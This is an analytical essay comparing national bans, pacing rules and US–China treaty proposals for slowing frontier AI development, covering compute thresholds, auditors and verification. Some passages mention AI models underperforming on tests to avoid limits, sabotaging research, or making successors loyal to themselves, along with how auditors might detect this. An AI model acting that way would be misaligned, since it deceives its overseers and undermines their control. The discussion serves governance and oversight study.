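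The list resembles the Sanders–Casar bill in its ban on ASI, its concern about self-improvement and its charters for developers. The big difference is ControlAI's claim that if countries carry out Phase 0 properly, nobody should be able to build superintelligence for 20 years.

Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that rivalry between states does not destroy the national measures. An international commission would set and monitor common rules, a tribunal would hear disputes, and a joint laboratory would do advanced research under shared control. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would use the time to learn how to build powerful AI that people can reliably control.

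Phase 0 is best read as many national bans in parallel, with no treaty to coordinate them. ControlAI addresses countries in the plural, and its measures are national laws and regulators that each government can set up without waiting for the others. But the 20-year claim is about what anyone in the world could build, so it can hold only if every country able to host a frontier developer adopts and enforces the measures. If the United States adopted Phase 0 alone, it would gain only the catch-up time.

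This makes the first phase easy to start but hard to complete. The plan needs the widest participation in this phase but has the fewest means of securing it, because the common institutions come later. Participants in a 2025 policy sprint on the plan made a related criticism, that it gives states too little incentive to join.

How serious this is depends on whether governments believe anyone could control superintelligence. Governments that believe nobody could control it would need only assurance that the others had stopped, which inspections and published enforcement records might provide. A government that believes it could control superintelligence and dominate the rest would do best if everyone else adopted Phase 0 while it continued development, so it would need a reward for joining or a penalty for staying out.

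Most governments have not said which of these they believe, and their views could change quickly after an accident. Still, 20 years is a long time to rely on agreement about a danger nobody has yet seen. ControlAI called for a treaty in 2026, and a treaty could provide the missing incentives. Without one, the 20-year figure for Phase 0 depends on the hardest part of the politics having already succeeded.

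### What a national law can achieve

The main advantage of a statute is that one government can enact it alone. It also stops all the companies in the country on the same day, which they cannot easily arrange themselves because each fears that its competitors will carry on if it stops.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites remarks by the heads of two AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders' office used these remarks to support an American moratorium, but they fit an international agreement better, because a US law would meet only the part of Hassabis's condition that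 concerns American companies and none of Amodei's.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the objection of people who would accept binding rules but want China to accept them too.

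A law can also create the inspectors that a treaty would need. Before a government can show another country that its companies have stopped, it has to know who is training what, and where. The department proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown. Its staff would learn which records are reliable and how companies try to hide training runs. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to have a national authority for similar reasons. If the United States had such an authority for AI when talks with China became serious, the two governments could spend less time working out what inspectors should do. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections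 and safety standards", which would need such inspectors.

The third advantage is credibility. A government that has already stopped its own companies, and accepted real losses by doing so, gives others better evidence of its intentions than one that only offers to stop. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares the agreements he wants with those of the Cold War. Most of the famous ones, such as START, limited both superpowers together, so they are a better precedent for starting with a treaty than for starting with a national ban.

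Biological weapons are the closest Cold War example of one country going first. President Nixon renounced the American programme in November 1969, which probably helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have found it. Nixon had also given up weapons that his advisers thought had little military use, and few people in Washington think that about frontier AI.

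### Developers outside the law

An American ban would not stop a Chinese company from training a larger model in China. The effect would show first in the measured gap between American and Chinese models. If that gap shrinks by about a month every month, the halt has not slowed China at all, while a slower rate would mean the halt has delayed China in catching up.

Somebody has to keep measuring the American lead over foreign developers, using the same tests throughout. The duties the sponsors list for their new department concern the systems it regulates and do not include tracking foreign progress. A drafter should add that duty and require regular reports to Congress. Otherwise, legislators might not learn that the lead is gone until a Chinese company announces a better model.

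### Work that moves abroad

The ban might also drive American work to other countries. Three things would have to move: trained models, the people who know how to improve them, and enough chips. A company could copy a model's files abroad in hours. People take longer to move, although a small team of senior researchers has much of a company's expertise. Chips are the slowest to move, but an American company may not need to move any if it already rents data centres overseas. By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 H100s in a country without a limit would be enough for it to cross the bill's threshold every month.

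China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is probably the closest precedent for outlawing a kind of computing in one country. Miners shipped their machines abroad, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that the American share of world mining roughly doubled between April and August, to about 35%. By early 2022 about a fifth of the world's mining was again in China, much of it covert. So computing can leave a country within months, and even a government with strong control over its territory can miss much of what stays.

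Frontier training should be easier to contain than cryptocurrency mining. A mining machine can run almost anywhere with electricity and a slow internet connection. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, so the data center is easy to notice and expensive to rebuild elsewhere. The United States can also regulate its companies abroad. Congress has made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials anywhere in the world, and it could make an AI ban apply abroad in the same way. The United States could also deny advanced chips to countries that host banned work.

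A national ban has limited reach abroad. An American court can imprison a citizen who comes home, but it cannot dissolve a company that foreign owners have set up under foreign law. Export controls affect future chips much more than those already abroad. The Sanders–Casar bill makes export controls a policy but leaves the rules for later. The export restrictions in the data-centre moratorium bill go further, because they give a country that buys American chips a reason to pass a comparable law. They would have less effect on China, which already faces American chip controls and is trying to do without American suppliers.

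Early signs of relocation would appear in business records. American companies might transfer models to foreign subsidiaries, sign unusually large contracts for computing overseas, or apply to export chips that the ban had left idle. Groups of senior researchers might resign and join the same new company abroad. A strong model from that company would be the clearest sign, but by then the work would already have moved. If regulators want the earlier warnings, the law has to make companies report such transfers and contracts from its first day.

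### Repeal and neglect

A later majority can repeal any statute. The pressure to do so would grow as the halt went on, because people would see its costs every quarter but could not see the disaster it was meant to prevent. Investors would have idle data centres, and opponents could cite each new Chinese model as a reason to end the halt. The first sign of a move towards repeal would be amendments that raise the 10^25 limit or exempt particular uses, such as military or medical research. Party leaders would then put repeal in their programmes.

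A government can also leave the law in place and stop enforcing it. Congress could cut the department's budget. A president could appoint officials who grant a charter to every company that asks, or tell prosecutors to ignore violations. This is a greater danger than repeal, because it takes fewer votes and produces no single event for the public to notice. The signs would be vacant inspection posts, no refused charters, and known violations that go unpunished. Independent courts, a right for citizens to sue, and a duty to publish every charter decision would help, but none of these can replace an administration that wants the law to work.

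If foreign governments expect the next president to lift the ban, they have little reason to restrict their own companies in return, so the chance of repeal weakens the American example from the start. A treaty would only partly solve this. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and neither withdrawal required a vote in Congress. A statute is harder to abandon in one respect, because a president cannot withdraw from it by giving notice. The best protection for either is support from both parties, but the Sanders–Casar bill began with sponsors from only one side of American politics.

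## Starting with national limits on the pace of development

A government can slow frontier development without banning it, through rules that it tightens or relaxes as it learns more and perhaps later shares with other states. In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed four such rules for the United States: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a limit on which models may help with AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group would introduce them roughly in that order, from the easiest to the hardest to run well, but would use only one of the two middle rules. It developed the proposals in less than a week, so the numbers are starting points.

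### A pause that keeps the chips busy

During the pause, companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers, and would have to leave idle whatever those customers did not buy. They could still earn money from existing models but could not train new frontier models, even for internal use. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume. If dangerous capabilities seemed far enough away, it might skip the pause.

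Auditors with wide access to each company would check that compute reported as serving customers was really used for that. The group thinks harsh penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough without auditors. That is plausible for a complete pause, because a frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks and many employees would know about it.

A company could evade the pause through a friendly customer, which would buy access to the model, use it to generate and grade training data, and send the data back. The company could also save its customers' conversations and train on them later. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Auditors could look for customers that buy huge amounts of inference but have few users of their own, especially if they share owners or staff with the developer. If auditors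 missed the scheme, the first sign might be a new model after the pause that was much better than the permitted work could explain.

The pause would also stop safety experiments that need many chips. The group would like to exempt them, but most research probably advances both safety and capability, and companies know far more about their own work than a regulator does.

### Minimum shares of compute

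The compute shares are meant to avoid that problem. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least another 25% for safety research that it publishes or for nonprofit safety groups. That would leave up to 5% for capability research, including training.

Regulators would check that the company had published its results and code, except for approved omissions such as code that reveals a model's architecture, so they would not have to decide whether each experiment counted as safety research. A company that used this compute to improve capability would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

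Publication would deter American companies better than it would protect the American lead, because Chinese developers could also read any capability advance that a company published as safety work.

The group models the effect of these shares as if companies spent 10% of their compute on capability research, not 5%, because some safety research also makes models more capable:

| Use of compute | Share of total | Counted as capability research |
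|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 70% | 0% |
| Published safety research | 25% | 5% |
| Capability research | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 10% |

The 5% in the second row is based on the assumption that a fifth of the safety compute has the same effect as capability research. If half did, the total would be 17.5%, and if companies managed to use all of it for capability, the total would be 30%.

Cutting research compute to 10% slows progress by less than 90%. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before, so companies that give up a large share of their compute lose less ground than one might expect, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. A percentage cap also allows more research as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute grew tenfold, 10% of it would equal all the compute the company had at the start.

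AI Futures Project would have regulators measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute companies use for internal research and development. This cap would not rise if companies bought more chips, though better methods would still weaken it.

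Companies could also make their models underperform on tests to avoid tighter shares. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model a little further on AI research tasks, which would reveal hidden ability. Auditors could also use AI to search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

In Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes *Interconnects*, raises the more basic objection that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, regulators could still enforce a 70% share but would struggle to tell whether it was enough.

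### Only older models for AI research

Another way to slow development is to limit how much AI can speed it up. One such rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. A model finished in January could help from October, and any successor it helped to build would then have to wait nine months too. Companies could sell their newest models in the meantime, so the public would probably use each model before the company's own researchers did. The wait would also delay any chance for a model to sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

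This rule would slow progress less than the compute shares while models are weak and more when they are strong. AI Futures Project thinks it might appeal to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, because they would expect the rule to have little downside.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a shorter legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called these waits "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

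To enforce a wait, auditors would have to judge whether the work the company's models were doing counted as AI research. An engineer could pass off work on training software as ordinary programming. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them.

It is also hard to say when training ends, as a reader pointed out in a comment on AI Futures Project's post. A company could finish a model, let the nine months pass and keep updating it. Regulators could restart the nine months whenever the model's file changed, and auditors could detect changes with a digital fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint would not reveal secret use of a newer model, but a sudden rise in research output from a supposedly old model might.

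The same reader worried that models would become more capable without real-world feedback on whether they pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). Public use would provide some of that feedback but would show little about how a model behaves when it works on its own successor, which is the use the rule is meant to delay.

A nine-month wait may also be too long for one country alone. If China is about six months behind, its newest models match American models from six months ago, so Chinese researchers could use better AI assistants than American researchers could. American companies would still have far more compute, but keeping their researchers from having worse assistants would require a wait shorter than the American lead. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is short enough, but if Yoon is right, a wait that short would do little to slow development.

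### A ceiling on risk

AI Futures Project is concerned about pace because of the danger it creates, so the group would ideally regulate the danger itself. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. Regulators would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. Any company whose average exceeded a set limit, for example 1% a month, would have to make its work safer or slow down.

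A ceiling on risk scores would reward precautions that the other rules ignore. A company that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor could lower its score by withdrawing the model or by switching to a safer algorithm that needed ten times as much compute. The ceiling could also slow companies most when their models were most dangerous, whereas fixed compute shares add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak.

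The figure of 1% comes from the group's example of cutting the risk of an AI takeover from 75% at full speed to around 40%. Suppose three companies each run a 1% risk every month. The chance that all three avoid disaster in a given month is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. After 17 months it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 51 times, or about 60%, so the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%.

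Adding the monthly risks would give 51%, which is too high because the disaster can happen only once.

The sum assumes that all three companies stay exactly at the limit, that the assessors are right, and that nobody else adds any risk. It also assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If all three would fail at the same moment for the same reason, the total would be only about 16%.

The most important assumption is that the danger lasts 17 months. In the group's example, companies at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and pacing is meant to lengthen that period. If it lasted 36 months at the same monthly limit, the total risk would be about 66%, not far below the 75% at full speed. Keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of a little under 0.5% a month. A drafter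 should therefore limit the total risk over the whole period as well as the monthly rate.

Even 1% is a very permissive limit. The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour an aircraft flies. A limit of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the disaster would be far worse. The group acknowledges that its threshold is enormously high but thinks companies could still struggle to meet it when AI is changing quickly.

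The easiest way to evade the ceiling would be to persuade the assessors that dangerous work was safe. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that companies would find hard to game. A falling risk estimate at a company that had not changed its practices would be one warning sign. Nobody can check estimates of extinction risk against past cases, but AI Futures Project also suggests thresholds for lesser catastrophes. If smaller accidents happened much more often than the assessors predicted, regulators would have reason to distrust their extinction estimates too.

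The ceiling also gives officials more room for abuse. A government that disliked a company could press assessors to rate it as dangerous, and the bias would be hard to prove. Cheating on the compute shares is easier to prove, because whether a company used 70% of its compute for customers is a matter of fact rather than judgement.

In November 2026 two of the group's own researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argued that regulating models case by case would fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Common Dreams reported that they warned of "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. They were criticising Amodei's plan, but their argument applies equally to the risk ceiling that AI Futures Project had called its best guess at the ideal system. The problem is serious for a limit as precise as 1% a month, because assessors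 would have to be able to tell 1% from 3%.

### Auditors inside the companies

Embedded auditors would do most of the enforcement under all four options. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a similar role for outside evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that they would assess how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already has employee-level access to some of Anthropic's systems.

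But companies grant this access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Another reader of AI Futures Project's post warned that a company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm, then restrict access when an audit threatened its training. A reply pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right of entry, so banks cannot really refuse them. According to thezvi, the companies have already weakened their promises because full access is inconvenient and exposes intellectual property.

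A pacing law should give auditors a right of access that companies cannot withdraw. It should also fund more than one auditing organisation, since Schneider and colleagues describe METR as having a monopoly on trust. If METR made a mistake or lost its independence, no auditor of equal standing could replace it.

### The legal power to impose a pace

AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require pacing today with essentially no preparation. A reader of its post replied that no existing statute explicitly covers compute shares, training runs or limits on capability. The president could try to use emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court recently refused to let him use them for peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act was meant to increase factory output rather than restrict data centres. The reader estimated that a new statute and the rules under it would take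 four to six years, which could be too late for the dangers AI Futures Project expects.

Other readers answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government has already restricted AI models without a new law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The case suggests that the government can act fast, but the restriction was brief and applied to access to finished models, not to training. It therefore supports the group's claim more for a short emergency pause than for a system of audited compute shares.

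The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a statute. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs. Trump could still veto it, and Wiblin thinks Congress would struggle to override him. He is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft before training more powerful ones. That would slow any company with poor security, and better security would help preserve the American lead.

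Companies might instead agree among themselves to pace development, but competitors who agree to slow innovation risk breaking antitrust law, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. A government rule would largely avoid this problem because the companies would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement.

### Why the group would start at home

AI Futures Project gives three main reasons for limiting the pace of American AI development even without a deal with China. China might follow voluntarily. If it doesn't, the experience could still help set up an international system later. And the American lead leaves room to slow down for a while and speed up again if necessary. The group also expects American rules to take less time to set up than international ones, because no other government has to agree to them.

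By auditing American companies, officials would learn how to define customer service, recognise safety research and test unreleased models, which would help in talks with China. They would learn less about how to catch a foreign government that cheats.

The case for the United States acting alone is stronger if China depends heavily on American progress. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice their present lag, if they could not follow closely behind American ones. It concludes that limits on compute or on the use of AI for research would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. Mtslive's *America First* suggests that an American slowdown might slow the rest of the world without a treaty, but calls this speculation.

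Better estimates may not persuade Washington. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people there how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian argues that fear of losing to China leads people to overreact to selective evidence of Chinese progress, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse not to regulate. If Congress specified a sufficient lead in advance, politicians would find it harder to keep raising the requirement.

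Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that pacing would do more good than harm. They would first define when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and encourage companies to move resources into safer work only once it does. They also want any policy to avoid disadvantaging cautious countries or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. AI Futures Project's plan has trouble with both conditions, because limits on American companies alone put the more cautious country at a disadvantage, and the risk ceiling would give a regulator wide discretion.

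### What changes when the rules go international

The group would keep broadly the same rules in an agreement with China, like the one in AI 2040: Plan A, but it expects several things to change:

| Issue | American rules alone | Rules shared with China |
|---|---|---|
| Time gained | About a year at most | Years, perhaps decades |
| Acceptable risk | Hard to set, because Chinese developers remain free | Easier to set, because both countries' developers must comply |
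| Auditors | The US government chooses them | Both governments must agree on them |
| Pause without preparation | All compute serves outside customers | Each country may have to shut down most of its AI chips |
| Published research | Safety research | Possibly all AI research |
| Verification | Embedded auditors should be enough | Also needs hardware checks that a government cannot easily defeat, and a way to deal with hidden chips |
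| Unused compute | A smaller worry, because the rules are temporary | Could cause a very fast jump in capability if the agreement collapses |

The rule that is simplest to apply domestically could therefore be the most disruptive to apply internationally. American auditors could check a domestic pause while chips kept serving customers, but without preparation, the United States and China might trust each other to pause only if most of the chips were off.

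The risk ceiling needs skilled assessors and time to correct mistakes, so an American slowdown of a year at most could end before the system worked well. An international agreement could last long enough to build the system. A government starting alone would do better with the compute shares, which are cruder but easier to check.

### When to start

Everyone on the AI Futures Project team wants aggressive pacing by roughly the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, but they disagree about whether to start now. Some think starting now would clearly do more good than harm, while others expect it to make little difference or help only slightly. They disagree partly because they have different forecasts of when AI will reach that point.

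The value of early limits also depends on when the risk is greatest. They mostly add time before AI automates software engineering and add less time afterwards, so they are a poor use of the American lead if most of the risk comes later. They could still be worthwhile if companies used the time to improve security.

A government that plans to wait might also never act. Officials could change their minds, or keep arguing about whether AI had reached the milestone while it passed more dangerous ones. Early rules would set a precedent and give regulators practice. For these reasons, the whole team supports starting moderate pilots immediately.

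InfoCom reported that Anthropic voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. But a voluntary delay gives regulators little practice at limiting the pace of development, because the company decides how long the delay lasts and can end it at any time.

The disagreement over timing matters less for legislators than for regulators, because if a pacing law takes about four years to produce enforceable rules, Congress would have to start now to have them ready even by 2030, the latest of the team's median forecasts.

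## Starting with a US–China agreement

If the United States and China restrict AI development only after reaching an agreement, neither has to halt alone. The value of such a plan depends on how soon the restrictions start and what the two governments do until then.

In MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the US and Chinese governments move gradually from joint statements to a full halt. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, they stop new training first and negotiate lasting rules during the pause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. States would sign it early, but it would stop a model's development only if government safety institutes judged the model too dangerous.

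### What MIRI would ban

MIRI's central rule would ban every training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the rule would have banned it. Developers would need advance approval for any run between 10^22 and 10^24. American and Chinese inspectors would check the training code on site, and either side could refuse approval. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval.

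Companies could keep running their existing models but could add no more than 10^23 operations of training. MIRI counted 50 to 100 models that were already above the new limit in mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so no government could recall those.

The chip rules are meant to make the training limits enforceable. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

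The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus and can admit other countries later. MIRI expects nearly all other states to join because the two founders have so much influence. The founders could offer members security and access to permitted AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on countries that stay out. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily sign alongside Beijing. MIRI suggests that Taiwan instead declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, of which it is not a member.

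The council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspicious site or to find that a member has broken the agreement. While the United States and China are the only members, each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. In a serious dispute, each would then have to rely on what its own intelligence agencies could discover. If those agencies found credible evidence of work on superintelligence, the draft would let a member state use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes to stop it.

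MIRI wants the United States and China to continue their own intelligence work because it expects each to insist on its own analysis. That expectation is realistic, but it means the formal inspection system would work better against third countries than between the two that matter most.

### The stages before the halt

MIRI acknowledges that nobody has the political will for this agreement yet, so it adds two appendices on how governments might reach it. Appendix B lists steps that could begin today, none of which limit training. Most are for the US government, which would locate AI chips, fund technology that can report a chip's location and the kind of work it is doing, and set up a hotline with Beijing. MIRI also wants governments to avoid building covert data centres, because these would make an agreement harder to verify.

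Appendix C imagines six stages, which MIRI describes as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First declarations | Heads of state promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Chip tracking and research on verification begin. | US and China, perhaps with like-minded states | None |
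| 2. Exchange of information | Governments open secure channels, disclose their most important systems confidentially each year, and give notice of large training runs. | US and China, with voluntary disclosures by others | None |
| 3. Talks and trials | Governments negotiate the ban and test ways to check how chips are used. | US and China lead, and others make safety commitments | No treaty limit yet |
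| 4. Full agreement | The treaty's measures take effect. | All members | Ban above 10^24 |
| 5. Preparation for ASI | Researchers work on AI alignment, misuse and the social effects of ASI. | Executive Council and national institutions | Ban continues |
| 6. Safe development | Governments put the solutions into practice. | All members | Development of ASI may proceed |

The appendix gives no test for moving from one stage to the next. Elsewhere MIRI says only that governments would take more substantial steps as political will grows. The US and China discussed a hotline for AI incidents in autumn 2026. It would fit the second stage, but MIRI does not say in the plan that a working hotline should lead to talks about a ban.

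A drafter could add the missing tests. The third stage might begin once each government had compared the other's declared data centres with its own intelligence and found no large site missing. The fourth might begin once inspectors had shown, at a working data centre in each country, that they could tell training from inference. Governments could still refuse to proceed, but they would find it harder to blame technical problems.

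This sequence is weak because its first three stages give governments more information about training without slowing it. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued through three years of talks, a run of 10^24 operations would then produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. To keep the 10^24 limit as strict as it is now, negotiators would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^22. After nine years, the time START took, they would have to lower it to about 5 × 10^19. No inspectorate could police that limit, because a single H100 could reach it in 14 hours.

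MIRI also argues against waiting. If companies train a model that can do AI research by itself before the halt begins, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how companies train them, which would require far more intrusive checks. The staged version of the plan allows much of the delay that MIRI warns about.

Once the treaty was in force, MIRI would move quickly, and start with the largest clusters:

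| Cluster size, in H100s | Authorities should be monitoring it by | Time to reach 10^24 operations at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

For these sizes, inspectors would arrive at about the time the owner could first complete a banned run. The largest clusters are an exception, since 100,000 H100s could complete one in under three hours. The schedule also assumes that governments already know where every cluster above 1,000 H100s is, so they would have to do much of the work in Appendix B before they signed. The treaty text is stricter than the schedule. It gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every group above the 16-chip limit, whereas the schedule leaves the smallest groups until the second year. A drafter would need to choose between the two deadlines.

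### Pause first, negotiate afterwards

AI 2040: Plan A addresses the problem of delay by starting with a US–China agreement. In the scenario, the US government realises that it has lost control of the situation and makes a deal with China, without which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029, according to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will have completely taken over AI research by the end of 2028, so on his timeline even a decision in 2028 would leave little time.

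In *Executive summary*, an outside writer's account of the scenario, the US and China first agree to a temporary pause, and the rest of the world follows. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training stops. Training resumes only after a long negotiation, when a joint regime is ready.

Because companies are not training new models during the main negotiations, the talks can take longer without making the eventual limits obsolete. The two sides can also settle the hardest terms after the pause begins, but they need a way to verify it from the first day. AI Futures Project acknowledges that if nobody has prepared for this, each country may have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other that it has stopped.

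Inference-only retrofits would avoid such a shutdown. Inference mostly runs on much smaller groups of chips than frontier training does, so equipment that limits traffic between groups could block a large training run while letting customers keep using existing models. MIRI's draft also has governments install bandwidth limiters before its own agreement starts.

The cost of verification looks small. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. He expects the first verification equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Time is the bigger constraint. Kokotajlo urges engineers to build and test inference-only kits now, and thinks AI companies should be setting up divisions for the work. If the kits are not ready when a president decides to act,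 the choice will be between a pause nobody can verify and one that switches off most of the chips.

Each side would track chips to look for machines that the other had not declared. MIRI estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough to exceed MIRI's training limit in an afternoon. Kokotajlo replies that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That is a good answer once training has resumed, but not during the pause, when the open projects are stopped. *Executive summary* warns that the danger of a secret defector grows as the pause gets longer.

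After the pause, companies would have to publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters, though customers' conversations would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could see what those companies were doing. Kokotajlo thinks this openness would help safety research and make unsafe practices easier to spot. It would also let companies and countries that are behind catch up. He wants this because he thinks it would be terrible for a few companies or one president to control all the most capable AI.

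MIRI would prohibit much of the research that Plan A would publish. It notes that one invention, the transformer architecture behind language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. If a similar discovery were published under Plan A, everyone would have it, including anyone with hidden chips. A reader raised this objection and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. A Plan A author replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to restrictions if governments could limit the harm.

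### Mutually assured compute destruction

In Plan A, the world keeps building data centres after the deal. Kokotajlo estimates that if the deal collapsed, the two countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had when they signed. He therefore wants them to destroy the data centres built since the deal if that happens, so that both are roughly back where they started.

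Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how a US–China agreement would work. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted messages to continue. China's data centres would be in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. If either government caught the other breaking the deal, it could disable the other's machines, but would have to expect the other to retaliate in the same way.

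Whether the extra compute is an acceptable risk depends on how dangerous the world would have been without a deal. Forethought argues that if an uncontrolled burst of AI progress was already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented such a burst, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the chips built under the deal could cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. So someone who is only moderately worried has more reason than a pessimist to insist on a working destruction mechanism before the new data centres open.

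*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* doubts that vulnerable data centres would deter the two countries from violating the agreement, especially in small ways. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work and machines produce most of what people live on. If a Chinese company ran one forbidden experiment, the United States would have to choose between ruining both economies and ignoring the violation, and would probably ignore it. Several such violations could give China a real advantage. A smaller penalty, such as switching off 5% of the offender's chips for a month, would be a more believable threat.

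### Sign now, stop later

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require the least of governments at the start. Scholefield and colleagues, who proposed it, say its members would have to include the United States and China. Two of the three authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. States would agree on a compute threshold, above which every developer would have to accept audits of its security and management and tests of its models during training. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they used. These duties would apply as soon as the treaty took effect.

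National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and judge the models. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, governments would have to make sure its developer paused work on it.

Each country might end up judging its own companies. The most thorough tests need access to a model's inner workings and often a security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The US would then have to accept a Chinese body's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and China would have to accept an American institute's findings about American models. China had no official safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese bodies together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest international inspectors for checks on data centres, and these inspectors might reduce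 the suspicion if governments also let them attend the model tests.

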